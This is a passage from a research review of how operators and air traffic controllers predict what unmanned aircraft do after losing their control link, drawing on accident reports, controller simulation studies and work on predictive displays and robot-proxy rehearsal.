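In home mode, the drone would not respond to the joystick unless the pilot first sent a "hold" or "manual" command from the laptop. The pilot reported trying "hold" without success, but the ATSB found no such command in the recorded data. It could not determine why the link had failed, and did not establish whether the link returned in time for a command to get through. The home point was so far away that the drone would have had to fly faster than sound to reach it within its maximum flight time of one hour. The pilot lost sight of the drone, and searchers never found it.

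As the ATSB points out, the drone would have flown the same way if the pilot had selected home mode with the link working. In that case, though, the pilot could have cancelled the command on seeing the drone head out of the area.

### The Stalker XE and a correct response that lasted one second

In the next accident, the stored plan was correct and the aircraft started it, but a software error then overrode it. The Lockheed Martin Stalker XE in ATSB's *Collision with terrain involving Lockheed Martin Stalker XE VTOL UAS* (2017) takes off vertically on four rotors and then changes to flying on its wings, usually within a minute. On 24 October 2016, at Mount Disappointment in Victoria, it climbed to 300 feet but did not change over. It had also flown into a gap in coverage directly above its ground antenna. The ATSB's account gives this sequence:

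- The link failed 1 minute 20 seconds after launch.
- Two seconds later, the autopilot issued the correct response, which was to hold its altitude, fly to the launch point, descend and land. (Elsewhere in the report, the ATSB says that this response starts only after more than five seconds without contact.)
- One second after that, a coding error produced another command, which kept the aircraft hovering.
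- After about five minutes of hovering, the operator sent an "abort" command and noticed that the link was down.
- About 30 seconds later, the operator restored contact through a backup radio, but still could not control the aircraft.
- About 11 minutes after launch, the power failed and the aircraft fell to the ground.

Hovering takes far more power than flying on the wings. The designers had built the wiring to carry climb power for two minutes, and testers had tried three. The aircraft had passed both times well before the operator sent the abort command. Heat from the current melted the solder on a power connector while the battery still had charge. An operator who predicted the flight time from the battery alone would have expected the aircraft to fly for longer than it did.

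The operator also wrongly thought that the control station would keep sending the abort command until the aircraft acknowledged it. Once contact returned, he could not select the command again. For roughly the last four minutes of the flight, he had a working link but no suitable command to send.

### The Fire Scout near Washington

Something similar may have happened to a US Navy MQ-8B Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, on 2 August 2010. Its operators lost contact with it about 75 minutes after it took off from Patuxent River in Maryland (FlightGlobal, 2010). It should have returned to base, but flew about 20 nautical miles in the wrong direction and entered restricted airspace around Washington. A Navy spokesman said it was still about 40 miles from the city (CBS News, *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace*). The Navy blamed a software anomaly.

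The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010), which draws on reporting by Aviation Week, gives a possible explanation for why the helicopter did not follow its correctly stored plan. A command apparently reached the helicopter just as it was about to start its lost link routine and made it abandon the routine, though this detail is second-hand. The transponder was still signalling to air traffic control that the helicopter had lost contact, and the operators regained control through another ground station.

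The Stalker and Fire Scout operators could have known their stored plans perfectly and still predicted the wrong behaviour, because the plans did not show the software faults.

### When the aircraft does not detect the loss

The UK Air Accidents Investigation Branch's *Tekever AR5 Evolution MK 2.3, G-TEKG* (2025) describes an undetected power loss during a flight from Lydd Airport on 14 February 2025. Unplugging a laptop's power supply apparently tripped a circuit breaker on the control station's backup power unit. The crew started a petrol generator, but it did not help because they had connected it through the same unit. The battery had less than six minutes left, and the crew then lost control of the aircraft.

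The aircraft could return to base automatically if it lost its link. But it was still receiving the link's "heartbeat", a signal that the link is alive, even though the ground control systems were not working. It therefore flew a holding pattern, as configured, and would have continued until someone turned off the heartbeat or restored communications. The crew swapped in another power unit, regained basic control after 18 minutes and landed the aircraft safely.

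Someone who knew only about the automatic return would have looked for the aircraft in the wrong place. The AAIB does not record what the crew expected, so it is unclear whether they made this mistake. Controllers could see the aircraft throughout because its transponder was working.

Operators can also make the opposite mistake of assuming that an aircraft has lost its link when something else is wrong. On 1 March 2026, a Norwegian Coast Guard drone accelerated, stopped responding to its pilot and hit a building in Harstad harbour. The Norwegian Safety Investigation Authority's *Report on military aviation incident involving a Skyranger drone* (2026) attributes the loss of control to "combined environmental impacts", and its English summary does not establish that the link failed.

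Two British cases show how investigators can tell a lost link from other faults. AAIB's *Velos V3* (2026) concerns a drone helicopter that fell in Wales after several of its control channels jumped to abnormal values. When the manufacturer disconnected the radio in tests, the channels stayed at their last values. The AAIB therefore concluded that interference was more likely than a complete loss of connection, and that it probably came from the drone's own transponder. In AAIB's *Experimental Drone Variant 4J* (2026), a test drone left its permitted area after what the AAIB calls a loss of command and control, but the operator could still order it to end its flight. The operating company traced the problem to a faulty navigation module. An operator who mistakes a fault like this for a lost link may wait for a contingency plan that never starts.

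### Six sources of error

The cases point to six sources of error, and one accident can involve several of them.

| Source of the error | Example | What someone could have checked beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| **The stored plan is wrong** | Ballina: the home point was about 1,200 km away | The distance from take-off to the home point |
| **The right plan is not shared** | Nogales: CBP changed the route without telling controllers | The route currently stored in the aircraft |
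| **People rely on past cases** | Nogales: earlier aircraft had returned to Libby | Whether the plan had changed since those flights |
| **The vehicle cannot carry out the plan** | Nogales: the engine had stopped; Stalker XE and Fire Scout: software faults intervened | Little, unless testing had already exposed the fault |
| **One fault disables both the link and tracking** | Nogales: the satellite link and transponder shut down on battery power | Which systems stay on when the engine stops |
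| **The vehicle does not detect the loss** | Lydd: the aircraft still received a heartbeat | Which signal the aircraft uses to detect a loss |

The plan at Nogales was "right" only in the sense that the aircraft would follow it, since it did not match the FAA's authorisation.

Of the errors that combined at Nogales, the loss of tracking did the most to let the wrong prediction persist. If the transponder had stayed on and nothing else had changed, the controllers could have seen the aircraft descending on an unexpected course, whatever they had assumed about the plan. If CBP had instead shared the stored route, the controllers would have known where to look, but not that the aircraft was gliding down. If the engine had kept running, the supervisor would still have been waiting for a landing while the aircraft flew its loop, possibly for many hours.

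Better briefings can correct a mistaken idea of the plan, but the vehicle may still fail to carry it out. Suppose a controller knows the current plan in 90% of link losses, the aircraft detects the loss in 98%, and it can carry out the plan in 97%. If these are independent, and the controller is right only when all three hold, the controller predicts correctly in 0.90 × 0.98 × 0.97, or about 86%, of link losses. If the controller always knew the plan, this would rise to about 95%. The remaining errors would come from the aircraft and might surprise people more, because everyone would have good reason to trust the plan.

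### How often do people predict correctly?

Accident reports cannot answer this question, because investigators mostly study cases in which something went wrong. The AAIB's *Tekever AR5 Evolution Mk 2, G-TEKV* (2023) is an exception. On 17 January 2023, an antenna fault cut off an aircraft's satellite link over the English Channel. The aircraft followed its stored route inside the airspace set aside for it, and a backup link restored control about two minutes later. The operating company sets these routes before take-off in coordination with air traffic control, and the AAIB found that the aircraft had "behaved as anticipated". Many lost links that end this uneventfully probably never lead to a published report.

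Published reports can make wrong predictions look much more common than they are. Suppose that people predict the vehicle's behaviour wrongly in 20 of 1,000 lost links and correctly in the rest. If investigators publish reports on half of the wrong predictions but only two of the correct ones, ten of the 12 reports describe a wrong prediction. A reader might conclude that people are usually wrong, when they are wrong 2% of the time. The reports show that a type of error can happen, and often how, but not how common it is.

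Even a complete count of correct predictions would not show how well people understood the plan. Before the Nogales crash, controllers who expected a return to Libby were right, although they did not know what the authorisation specified. They expected the same on the night of the crash and were wrong.

Investigators also have limited evidence of what people expected at the time. The NTSB learned of the controllers' assumptions from interviews after the crash. Nobody had recorded the telephone calls between the pilot, the controllers and others during the search, so the NTSB could not assess how well they communicated. To measure how often predictions are correct, someone would have to ask operators and controllers for their predictions whenever a link fails, before anyone knows the outcome, and include the losses that end uneventfully.

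## How much warning do people need before the vehicle changes course?

A correct prediction is useful only if people have time to act on it. Air traffic controllers cannot instruct an unmanned aircraft that has lost its link, so they have to move other traffic out of its way. They must notice the loss, learn what the aircraft will do, tell neighbouring sectors and redirect nearby traffic, preferably before the unmanned aircraft turns.

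The time between the last signal and the change of course has three parts. The loss timer runs first, usually without the controller knowing. When it expires, the aircraft switches to code 7400. The plan delay lasts from then until the controller learns the contingency plan, and the turn delay lasts from that point until the aircraft leaves its route. For example, an aircraft with a 30-second timer, a two-minute plan delay and a four-minute turn delay will turn six and a half minutes after the last signal. Its controller has six minutes' warning that something is wrong but knows the plan only for the last four.

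### How quickly do controllers notice the loss?

Dean, Lubkowski and colleagues (2012), in *Unmanned Aircraft System Loss of Link Procedure Evaluation Methodology*, modelled the first step. They were students at George Mason University working for MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. MITRE had already run a simulation in which controllers responded to a radio-failure signal flashing on their screens. The students fitted a curve to those response times:

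*T* = 3 + *W*

Here *T* is the recognition time in seconds and *W* follows a Weibull distribution, a standard curve for waiting times, with a shape of 1.14 and a scale of 56.7 seconds. The chance that a controller has still not noticed after *t* seconds is e^(−((*t* − 3)/56.7)^1.14), for *t* above 3. Because the shape is slightly above 1, a controller who has not yet noticed the signal becomes slowly more likely to notice it in each further second that it flashes. With a shape of 1, that chance would stay constant.

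The scale parameter is 56.7 and the shape parameter is 1.14, since the formula in the students' spreadsheet multiplies by 56.7 and uses 1.14 in the exponent. The formula also reproduces their published average of 57 seconds. If the two values were swapped, practically every controller would notice after about four seconds.

| Time since the signal began | Losses the controller has not yet noticed |
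|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 65% |
| 60 seconds | 37% |
| 120 seconds | 10% |
| 180 seconds | 2.6% |
| 240 seconds | 0.6% |

Half of the losses are noticed within about 44 seconds, but the slow responses matter more for safety. In the procedure the students tested, the aircraft made its first manoeuvre after three minutes, when the controller would not yet have noticed the signal in about one loss in 40. That risk fell to almost zero when they replaced the Weibull curve for recognition times with a bell curve that had the same average and a standard deviation of 30 seconds. An average recognition time is therefore not enough to set a safe delay. In their slides, Dean and colleagues say they chose the Weibull curve because it had the largest *r*², a measure of overall fit, but a curve can fit well overall and still be wrong about the slowest few responses.

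Dean and colleagues put the chance of a potential loss of separation with an undetected aircraft at 9.8%. (Aircraft lose separation when they come closer together than the rules allow.) That figure is close to the chance that the controller has still not noticed at 120 seconds, when a conflict first becomes possible. If a conflict is equally likely to arise at any moment between 120 and 320 seconds, as they assumed, it would come before the controller noticed only about 2% of the time. Even the 2% applies only if another aircraft is already on a conflicting course, and the model does not estimate how often that happens.

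The model also covers only part of a controller's task. It uses responses to the older radio-failure signal, not code 7400, and leaves out the pilot's call, which might alert the controller sooner. It also assumes the controller already knows what the aircraft will do next. At Nogales, the controllers noticed something was wrong but expected the aircraft to take a different route.

### Does a later turn make the controller's job easier?

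Fern and colleagues tested this with 12 retired controllers, who had about 25 years' experience on average and had all worked the Southern California airspace in the simulation. Each controller handled ten 17-minute runs, guiding arrivals towards Los Angeles while one Predator-like drone crossed the sector. There were five conditions, each run twice:

- The drone flew normally.
- It lost its link and turned for home one minute later.
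- It lost its link and turned for home eight minutes later.
- It lost its link, kept to its course and returned to its programmed altitude after one minute.
- It lost oil pressure and immediately began an emergency landing.

The researchers expected sudden or large manoeuvres to make the controllers' work harder and less safe. Their measurements did not bear this out:

| Measure | Lowest average | Highest average |
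|---|---|---|
| Losses of separation per run | 0.46 (emergency landing) | 0.83 (turn after one minute) |
| Time to accept an aircraft from the next sector | 57.5 seconds (kept course) | 62.7 seconds (emergency landing) |
| Time each crewed aircraft spent in the sector | 458 seconds (turn after eight minutes) | 466 seconds (normal flight) |
| Workload, as rated by controllers from 1 to 7 | 3.6 (turn after eight minutes) | 4.0 (normal flight) |

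None of these differences was statistically significant. Controllers even gave their highest workload ratings to the runs in which nothing went wrong.

Yet they had clear preferences among the four contingencies, and their average ranking was the same for safety, efficiency and workload. The drone that kept its course and changed altitude by only 1,000 feet came first, the turn after eight minutes second, the turn after one minute third, and the emergency landing, with its descent of roughly 10,000 feet, last.

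The two turns for home differed only in timing, so their ranking is the most direct evidence that controllers value a longer warning. But the short runs may have exaggerated the benefit. In the altitude condition, the link failed more than five minutes into the run. If it failed at the same point in the other conditions, controllers had less than four minutes to experience the consequences of the eight-minute turn before the run ended.

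### Why the null result is not reassuring

With 12 controllers and two runs each, the experiment could easily have missed an important effect. The one-minute turn averaged 0.83 losses of separation per run, with a standard error of 0.27 and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.24 to 1.42. The true rate for that turn could therefore be less than half the overall average of 0.60, or more than twice that average.

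The experiment was even less suited to finding rare but serious conflicts. The controllers handled 72 lost links in total. If one lost link in 100 led to a serious conflict that would not otherwise have happened, the chance of seeing none in 72 would be 0.99^72, or about 48%.

The study also had no run without a drone, so it can show whether a lost link is worse than a normal drone flight, but not whether either is worse than ordinary traffic. Fern and colleagues point out that the drone's presence alone might have raised workload so much that a lost link could add little. They also did not test a deliberately disruptive procedure, such as circling on the spot as soon as the link failed. Worse scores under such a procedure would have shown that their measures could detect disruption.

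The participants may have coped unusually well, too. Controllers in that sector regularly handle slow police helicopters among the airliners, and some told the researchers that the job attracts people who enjoy a heavy workload. The researchers had explained beforehand that drones might return to base or hold their course after losing contact, and a scripted pilot called to report each emergency. The controllers also saw the same traffic pattern ten times, with different call signs. A less experienced controller with no briefing and no call might have struggled.

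The experiment shows that skilled controllers can handle one orderly lost link in busy traffic without obvious harm, but regulators cannot tell from it how short the warning can safely be.

### One minute or four, then two minutes or four

Thompson and colleagues (2020) varied the amount of warning in an FAA simulation. Ten working controllers from seven centres managed simulated high-altitude traffic near Oakland, California. Each worked alone, without the assistant that many centres provide. Nine had handled unmanned aircraft before.

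The plan delay was one or four minutes, and the turn delay was two or four. The controller received the new route in one of three ways: the pilot read it over the radio, a researcher playing the supervisor handed over a printed copy, or it appeared on the controller's screen, ready to accept with a few clicks. Combining the delays and delivery methods made 12 conditions. Each controller also worked one run in which the aircraft lost its link but stayed on its route, and one with no lost link.

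The delivery method made the clearest difference. Controllers had to enter the new route into the air traffic computer so that it could warn the sectors ahead. The researchers timed this step from when the controller received the route.

| | Pilot reads it out | Printed copy | On screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First entry** | 105 seconds | 43 seconds | 58 seconds |
| **Final corrected entry** | 228 seconds | 110 seconds | 63 seconds |
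| **Workload from the lost link (1 to 10)** | 5.8 | 5.4 | 3.5 |
| **Overall safety rating (1 to 10)** | 7.7 | 8.7 | 9.4 |

When the aircraft waited two minutes before turning, it often turned before the controller had finished entering a route read out by the pilot. The route had seven elements, which the controller had to write down, read back and type in while handling other traffic. Entering a printed route took almost two minutes on average, so many of those entries were also late.

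The comparison is not quite fair to the pilots, because the researchers used radio delivery only when the pilot could still talk to the controller, and the other two methods only when that contact had failed. Controllers therefore seemed to prefer losing radio contact, probably because it spared them the dictation. A pilot who could talk while the route appeared on screen might have scored best, but the experiment did not include that combination.

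Controllers also wanted to know the plan quickly. On a scale from 1 (very negative) to 10 (very positive), they rated a one-minute wait for the plan 8.4 and a four-minute wait 3.7. But when the pilot read out the route, they rated overall safety lower after one minute (6.9) than after four (8.5). Some said that one minute gave them too little time to prepare after seeing the code, which suggests that a long message can come too soon.

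The ratings of the turn delay are harder to interpret. Controllers reported less workload with a four-minute delay than with a two-minute one, and felt that they had resolved the lost link more safely. Yet they rated the overall safety of the four-minute runs slightly lower, at 8.4 against 8.7. When asked directly at the end, they preferred four minutes, but not by a statistically significant margin. Some said the traffic had put less pressure on them than real traffic could. Only three losses of separation occurred in the whole study, and none involved the aircraft that had lost its link, so the researchers could not use them to compare the delays.

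### How the six minutes add up

In their abstract, Thompson and colleagues recommend that controllers receive the plan within two minutes and that the aircraft not turn for at least four minutes after that, particularly if controllers lack automated help. In the body of the report, however, they accept a plan delay of up to four minutes, though they prefer less, and advise a turn delay of more than four minutes. They did not test a two-minute plan delay, so that figure is a judgement that falls between the two delays they tested. The evidence for waiting at least four minutes before the turn comes mainly from the entry times and the controllers' comments.

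The entry times show how much slack the recommendation leaves. Suppose the controller receives the plan exactly two minutes after code 7400 appears, the aircraft turns at six minutes, and each method takes its average time:

| Delivery method | Route fully entered | Time left before the turn |
|---|---|---|
| On screen | 3 min 3 s | 2 min 57 s |
| Printed copy | 3 min 50 s | 2 min 10 s |
| Pilot reads it out | 5 min 48 s | 12 s |

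A controller who receives the route on screen has almost three minutes left to concentrate on other aircraft. If the route is read out over the radio, the average controller barely finishes entering it before the turn, and a slower one finishes after. Nearly all controllers finished within seven minutes of receiving the route, though the slowest took more than ten. A seven-minute turn delay would therefore have given nearly everyone enough time, but it would bring the total warning to nine minutes.

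A route sent to a controller's screen can be missed. One controller never entered the route because he did not notice the small letter "T" that marked its arrival. Thompson and colleagues recommended adding a sound or a blinking light.

A longer warning also keeps the aircraft on its old route for longer. The two aircraft types in the simulation cruised at 214 and 330 knots, so in six minutes they would cover about 21 and 33 nautical miles. If the four-minute timer that the ICAO working paper proposed for high-altitude flight had run first, the faster aircraft would have flown 55 nautical miles since the last signal. That is acceptable only if the old route stays safe and the aircraft has enough fuel.

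The amount of warning also depends on whether the aircraft turns at a fixed time or a fixed place. The researchers had it turn at a named point on its existing route so that the controller could enter the exact new path at once. A turn at a set time would have left its position uncertain. They got the delays they wanted by adjusting when the link failed, which nobody can do in a real failure. If the next turning point is ten nautical miles ahead, an aircraft flying at 330 knots reaches it in less than two minutes. To guarantee six minutes at that speed, the plan would have to skip any point less than 33 nautical miles ahead, and the controller would have to know which point the aircraft would use.

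### What it costs not to know the plan

Until the plan arrives, a controller can protect other traffic by leaving more space around the aircraft. Dean and colleagues concluded from interviews that a prudent controller would probably do this. They assumed that horizontal spacing would increase from five nautical miles to 15, which gives the protected circle nine times the area, and that vertical spacing would increase from 2,000 feet to 4,000.

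They then used MITRE's traffic software to send four aircraft, including one drone, through the same airspace at about the same time. The software maintained normal spacing even when the drone could not respond, as long as its path was predictable. It could not maintain the larger spacing used for an unpredictable drone.

The students had hoped to measure workload by the number of manoeuvres, but the software ordered the most manoeuvres when the drone responded normally. It tended to move many aircraft a little, whereas a human controller would usually move as few as possible. The simulation is therefore better evidence of how uncertainty uses up airspace than of a controller's workload.

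People may not increase the spacing that much in practice. The controllers in Fern and colleagues' experiment mostly agreed that they had given the drone the same buffer as crewed aircraft. But a pilot had called them about each emergency, so they were not dealing with the unexplained silence the students had in mind.

### Publishing the route before the flight

If controllers already know the contingency plan, the plan delay could shrink almost to nothing. In the terminal-area volume of *Validation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems Contingency Procedures and Requirements*, Thompson, Sollenberger and colleagues (2019) tried this in the busier airspace around Oakland airport. They added lost link instructions as notes to the published charts that pilots and controllers already use for departures, arrivals and landings.

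Ten working controllers took part in pairs, one handling arrivals and the other departures. None had worked with unmanned aircraft before. At the end, all ten said that published procedures were a workable way to tell controllers what an aircraft would do. They also ranked the situations from easiest (1) to hardest (7):

| What the aircraft did | Average rank |
|---|---|
| Kept its link | 1.0 |
| Lost its link on arrival and landed as planned | 2.8 |
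| Lost its link on departure and returned directly | 3.5 |
| Lost its link on departure, circled once and returned | 3.9 |
| Lost its link while passing through and diverted to a nearby airport | 5.2 |
| Two aircraft lost their links at overlapping times | 5.4 |
| Lost its link and landed against the flow of traffic | 6.2 |

In the last case, the aircraft's landing direction was based on a weather forecast, but the wind changed after the link failed, and the airport reversed the direction of its traffic. The controllers knew where the aircraft was going but still had to hold departures on the ground until it landed. They handled about 20 departures per run, compared with 26 or 27 in the other arrival conditions.

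Having the aircraft circle tested whether a delay in the air would help. When the aircraft circled, there were five losses of separation, compared with eight when it returned directly, and fewer involved unmanned aircraft. But the controllers found circling slightly harder. These counts are too small to show that circling was safer, and controllers also have to keep a circling aircraft clear of other traffic. It mattered more to the controllers that the procedure stayed the same at a given airport.

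Controllers' workload rose from 3.9 to 5.2 on a ten-point scale when a lost link aircraft entered their sector, even though its route had been published. The experiment also did not show that charts alone would be enough, because the pilots could still talk to the controllers in every run. The controllers rarely looked up the published procedure because they could ask the pilots. If the radio had failed along with the command link, they would have had to find the right chart while the aircraft was already following it.

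### How often should controllers get the warning?

Warnings also take up controllers' time when the link soon returns. Strybel, Battiste and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of the Frequency of Lost Links on Air Traffic Controllers' Performance*, compared a short and a long limit on how long a message could take before the system declared the link lost. The system declared lost links twice as often with the short limit. Controllers performed better with the long limit and preferred it.

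This favours a longer loss timer, but a longer timer also means that controllers learn of a real loss later. If dropouts follow the exponential pattern assumed earlier for the survey drone, halving the number of loss declarations takes an extra 3.5 seconds when dropouts last five seconds on average, and an extra 42 seconds when they last a minute. A few extra seconds are worthwhile when most dropouts are short, but several extra minutes would leave controllers less time to prepare for the turn.

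### Do the results apply to small drones?

The controllers in these experiments managed large aircraft, which appeared on radar and flew among crewed traffic. More recent work has mostly studied the same setting. The cargo-flight simulation by Sakakeeny and colleagues had no human controllers, so it cannot show how much warning a person needs. The researchers note that US rules keep small drones below 400 feet, apart from conventional crewed aircraft. Usually no controller clears a path for a small drone, and the people who need the warning are its operator, anyone underneath it and the pilots of low-flying helicopters.

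The six-minute warning recommended for large aircraft does not suit the survey drone. In six minutes the drone would fly another 5.4 kilometres along its route, using battery power it might need to get home. Under its existing plan, it lands 340 seconds after the last signal, before six minutes have passed. A farmer in the landing area needs only enough time to walk clear, and the drone takes 40 seconds to descend from 80 metres.

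The sequence of tasks does carry over. Somebody still has to notice the loss, learn the plan and act, but a small drone leaves much less time for each step. Suppose the survey drone is working near an airfield. Its operator notices the frozen screen after ten seconds and takes another minute to reach the controller by phone. By then the drone has been flying home for 40 seconds and has covered 600 metres. If she had given the controller the route, return height and timer setting before take-off, he could warn a helicopter pilot as soon as she told him when and where the drone lost its link.

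## What helps an operator anticipate a vehicle that cannot report?

When a vehicle stops reporting, its operator can still use what she already knows. The contingency plan is usually the most useful part of that knowledge because it narrows down where the vehicle can be. Displays, rehearsals and explanations can help her apply what she knows, but they all depend on a model of the vehicle that may be wrong.

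### How much is it worth to know the plan?

An aircraft flying at 110 knots, the speed in Fern and colleagues' simulation, covers 11 nautical miles in six minutes. If nobody can see it or knows its plan, it may be anywhere within that radius, an area of about 380 square nautical miles. If the operator knows its straight route to within a mile either side, it must be in a strip 11 miles long and two miles wide, or 22 square miles, even if it slowed or came down on the way. If she also knows its speed to within 5%, the area shrinks to about two square miles.

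Wind, turns and doubt about the plan change these figures:

| What the operator knows | Area after six minutes (square nautical miles) |
|---|---|
| Last position and airspeed only | 380 |
| The same, in a 20-knot wind from an unknown direction | 530 |
| A straight route, to within a mile either side | 22 |
| The same, but the aircraft holds a compass heading in a 20-knot crosswind from an unknown side | 44 |
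| Two possible routes in different directions | 44 |
| A route with one left turn of 90 degrees at an unknown time | 100 |

A turn does not enlarge the circle, which already covers every heading. The strip bends but hardly grows if the operator knows where the aircraft will turn. If she doesn't know when it will turn, the area is more than four times as large.

Knowing the plan also becomes more valuable the longer the vehicle is out of contact, because the circle's area grows with the square of the time, while the strip's area grows only in proportion to it. After 12 minutes, the circle covers about 1,520 square miles and the strip covers 44.

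Even an unreliable prediction is useful. Suppose the aircraft came down after six minutes and, as in the earlier example of a controller's predictions, there is an 86% chance that it is in the predicted strip. Searchers who start with the strip and then cover the rest of the circle would search about 38 square miles on average before finding it, compared with about 190 without a prediction. But in the 14% of cases where the prediction is wrong, they would lose time searching the strip first, as the supervisor at Nogales lost time waiting for a landing.

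### Predictive displays

A predictive display runs a model of the vehicle forward from its last report and draws where the vehicle should be now. Engineers have long used such displays to cope with delay. *Predictive Interfaces for Long-Distance Tele-Operations* (Wheeler, Martin and colleagues, 2005) describes work with Robonaut, a humanoid robot NASA built to work alongside astronauts. An experienced operator took about 15 seconds to make it lift a handrail off a wall and drop it into a box. With a two-second round-trip delay, the task took about twice as long, because the operator moved the arm a little, waited for the video to catch up, then moved it again.

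The researchers let the operator work with a virtual robot that showed the real one's expected state. Their software also predicted from her hand movements which of two handrails she was reaching for, and turned that rail from green to red as the prediction became more certain. If she agreed, the real robot would grasp the rail by itself. The researchers preferred missed predictions to false ones, because after a missed prediction the operator could carry on by hand.

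This kind of forecast is fairly easy to make and correct over two seconds because the wall does not move, the robot does little without a command, and new video soon reveals any error. When a vehicle loses its link, it starts to act on its own, and the operator receives no new data to correct the forecast.

The simplest forecast assumes that the vehicle keeps its last speed and direction. For the survey drone, flying at 15 metres per second, the forecast can go wrong in several ways:

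| What the forecast missed | Error after 2 s | After 30 s | After 2 min |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drone's true speed is 5% lower than reported | 1.5 m | 23 m | 90 m |
| The drone brakes to a hover just after its last report | 6 m | 413 m | 1,763 m |
| The drone turns for home after 30 seconds, as planned | 0 m | 0 m | about 2,000 m |

The largest forecast error after two minutes comes from the drone following its crew's commands, so some designers limit how long they rely on such forecasts. *Integrated Guidance and Control of a Mother-Child UAV-UGV System for Cooperative Missions* (2026) describes a small drone that docks with a moving mothership. During short gaps in communication, the drone extrapolates the mothership's motion at constant velocity, but only for a limited time.

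For an outage of several minutes, a display needs to model the contingency plan as well as the vehicle's last known movement. It would show the survey drone continuing along its line for 30 seconds and then turning for home. If the battery was low at the last report, the display could add a second symbol showing where the drone would be if it had landed early. It should take the plan's settings from the vehicle, because the operator may misremember them. It also has to make clear that the symbol is an estimate, because a symbol that moves smoothly across the map looks very much like live data.

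### Rehearsing the plan before contact fails

An operator can run the same kind of model before launch, while she still has time to correct the plan. Research on exploration robots offers some evidence that this helps. In *Challenges to Grounding in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Stubbs, Hinds and Wettergreen (2006) report on two weeks spent observing scientists in Pittsburgh as they directed a rover in Chile. The scientists made mistakes in commanding the rover and interpreting its data, partly because they were far away and had different expertise from the engineers beside it.

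Stubbs (2008), in *Robot-Proxy Grounding*, built a "robot proxy", a program that stands in for the robot while it is out of reach. A user gives the proxy a plan, and the proxy checks it against a model of what the robot can do. In the evaluation, users directed a simulated robot to examine rocks for signs of life. The proxy could show them where the robot would start and finish, what each instrument would see and which readings would fail to overlap. People who used it worked more efficiently, collected better data and knew more about the robot's internal state than people who planned without it. Stubbs, Wettergreen and Nourbakhsh (2008), in *Using a Robot Proxy to Create Common Ground in Exploration Tasks*, also found that users formed more accurate mental models of the robot's capabilities.

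These users were planning tasks, but operators could easily use the same method to predict what a vehicle will do when it loses its link. Before take-off, the survey operator could simulate a loss of contact at several points on the route and watch what the drone would do. A simulation would have shown the drone at Ballina flying toward the Coral Sea, and would have shown the pilots at Nogales which way the aircraft would turn first.

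A rehearsal reveals only the problems that its model includes. It would have missed the coding error in the Stalker XE unless it had run the same software under the same conditions. Somebody also has to check the result, and the Ballina company's procedures did not include a check of the planned distance.

Operators can preview shorter actions in the same way. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a preview that shows the robot's next movements as a transparent copy of the robot, with an arm that turns red if it cannot reach the chosen position. At the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a competition for rescue robots, a team used previews to check each step of getting a robot out of a car, where a fall would have ended the run.

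The vehicle also needs information about what its operators want. *Robot-Proxy Grounding* points out that a robot without its users' expertise cannot be relied on to handle a surprise in a way that serves their goals. *Human-Computer Interaction Glow Up* (2021), a study of Mars rover planning, reports that it was hard to get operators to state the intentions behind their plans, and predicts that this will become harder as rovers make more decisions themselves. The survey operator may prefer losing the drone to having it land on the road, but unless she has put that preference into the plan, she has no reason to expect the drone to avoid the road.

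### Showing the decisions that matter

Nobody can rehearse every situation, so the operator needs to see the ones in which the vehicle's choice matters most. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, proposed a way to find them. In each situation *s*, the robot's software estimates a score *Q*(*s*, *a*) for how well the task will turn out if the robot takes action *a*. The situation is critical if the best action scores much better than the average one:

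max *Q*(*s*, *a*) − mean *Q*(*s*, *a*) > *t*

The designer chooses the threshold *t*. Suppose the survey drone can fly home, hover or land. Over farmland with a full battery, these actions score 95, 92 and 92, so the best one scores only 2 points above the average. Over a lake with a low battery, they score 80, 20 and 5, and the difference is 45. With *t* set to 20, the operator would study only the lake case.

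Huang and colleagues tested the idea with 60 people and two neural networks that steered a simulated car along a highway. The networks crashed about equally often, once per 700 and once per 640 time steps, but the worse one failed in simple traffic that the better one could handle. Participants saw each network's choices in ten critical situations, its choices in random situations, or a one-minute recording of its driving. They then said whether they would take control in various situations. Only those who saw the critical situations said they would take control significantly more often from the worse network than from the better one.

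An operator who has lost the link cannot take control, so she would have to use this information before launch to decide whether to fly over the lake. She would also need to know the task well enough to recognise a bad choice. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, 72 people judged a program that played the video game Pong. Almost half of those who had seen it act correctly in similar situations still wanted to take control at a critical moment.

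During the mission, a display can show what the vehicle is trying to do. *Bidirectional Communications in Human–Agent Teaming* (Wright, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2022) describes a US Army display that shows a robot's current goal, its priority and the loss it projects. The display follows a model that matches information to Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. The paper cites earlier evidence that more information of this kind improves an operator's awareness. Its own experiment varied a simulated robot's communication style and the workload of 32 participants, so it did not test the display. Workload affected performance more than communication style did, which suggests that a busy operator may not benefit fully from a well-designed message.

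A display like this freezes when the downlink fails, so it helps most if it already shows what would happen next. While the link is working, the survey drone could keep sending a short forecast of what it would do if contact failed at that moment, such as turn for home in 30 seconds, climb to 120 metres and land in about six minutes. The frozen screen would then still show a forecast based on the drone's own settings and last known state.

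### Can people learn to predict a robot's choices?

A fixed script is easier to learn than a policy, the rules by which a robot weighs one outcome against another. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) taught 39 people the policies of two robots in simple grid worlds. One was a taxi that carried a package and lost points for crossing mud. The other could pick up a skateboard, which reduced the points lost on each later step, so a detour to fetch it sometimes improved the total score. The screen showed mud and other objects as plain shapes so that people could not rely on what they already knew.

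All participants watched demonstrations, practised predicting the robot's path, and received corrections. One group did only that, another also explained its answers, and the third group corrected wrong paths and explained the mistakes. All three groups then predicted the robot's path in new settings, and 30 participants took another test a day or so later.

The teaching method made no statistically significant difference on either test. Which robot they were predicting made a larger difference, as people predicted the skateboard robot's path less well. Narayan attributes this to the robot's finer trade-offs. The two groups that gave explanations improved slightly after a day, while the other group got worse, but this difference was not significant either.

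Participants who explained their predictions by weighing possible gains and losses generally predicted better than those who copied earlier examples or restated the task, though some of these groups had only two to four people. If the result holds, an operator whose drone chooses between flying home and landing in a field should learn the value its software assigns to each outcome. A few recorded flights might not be enough to work this out.

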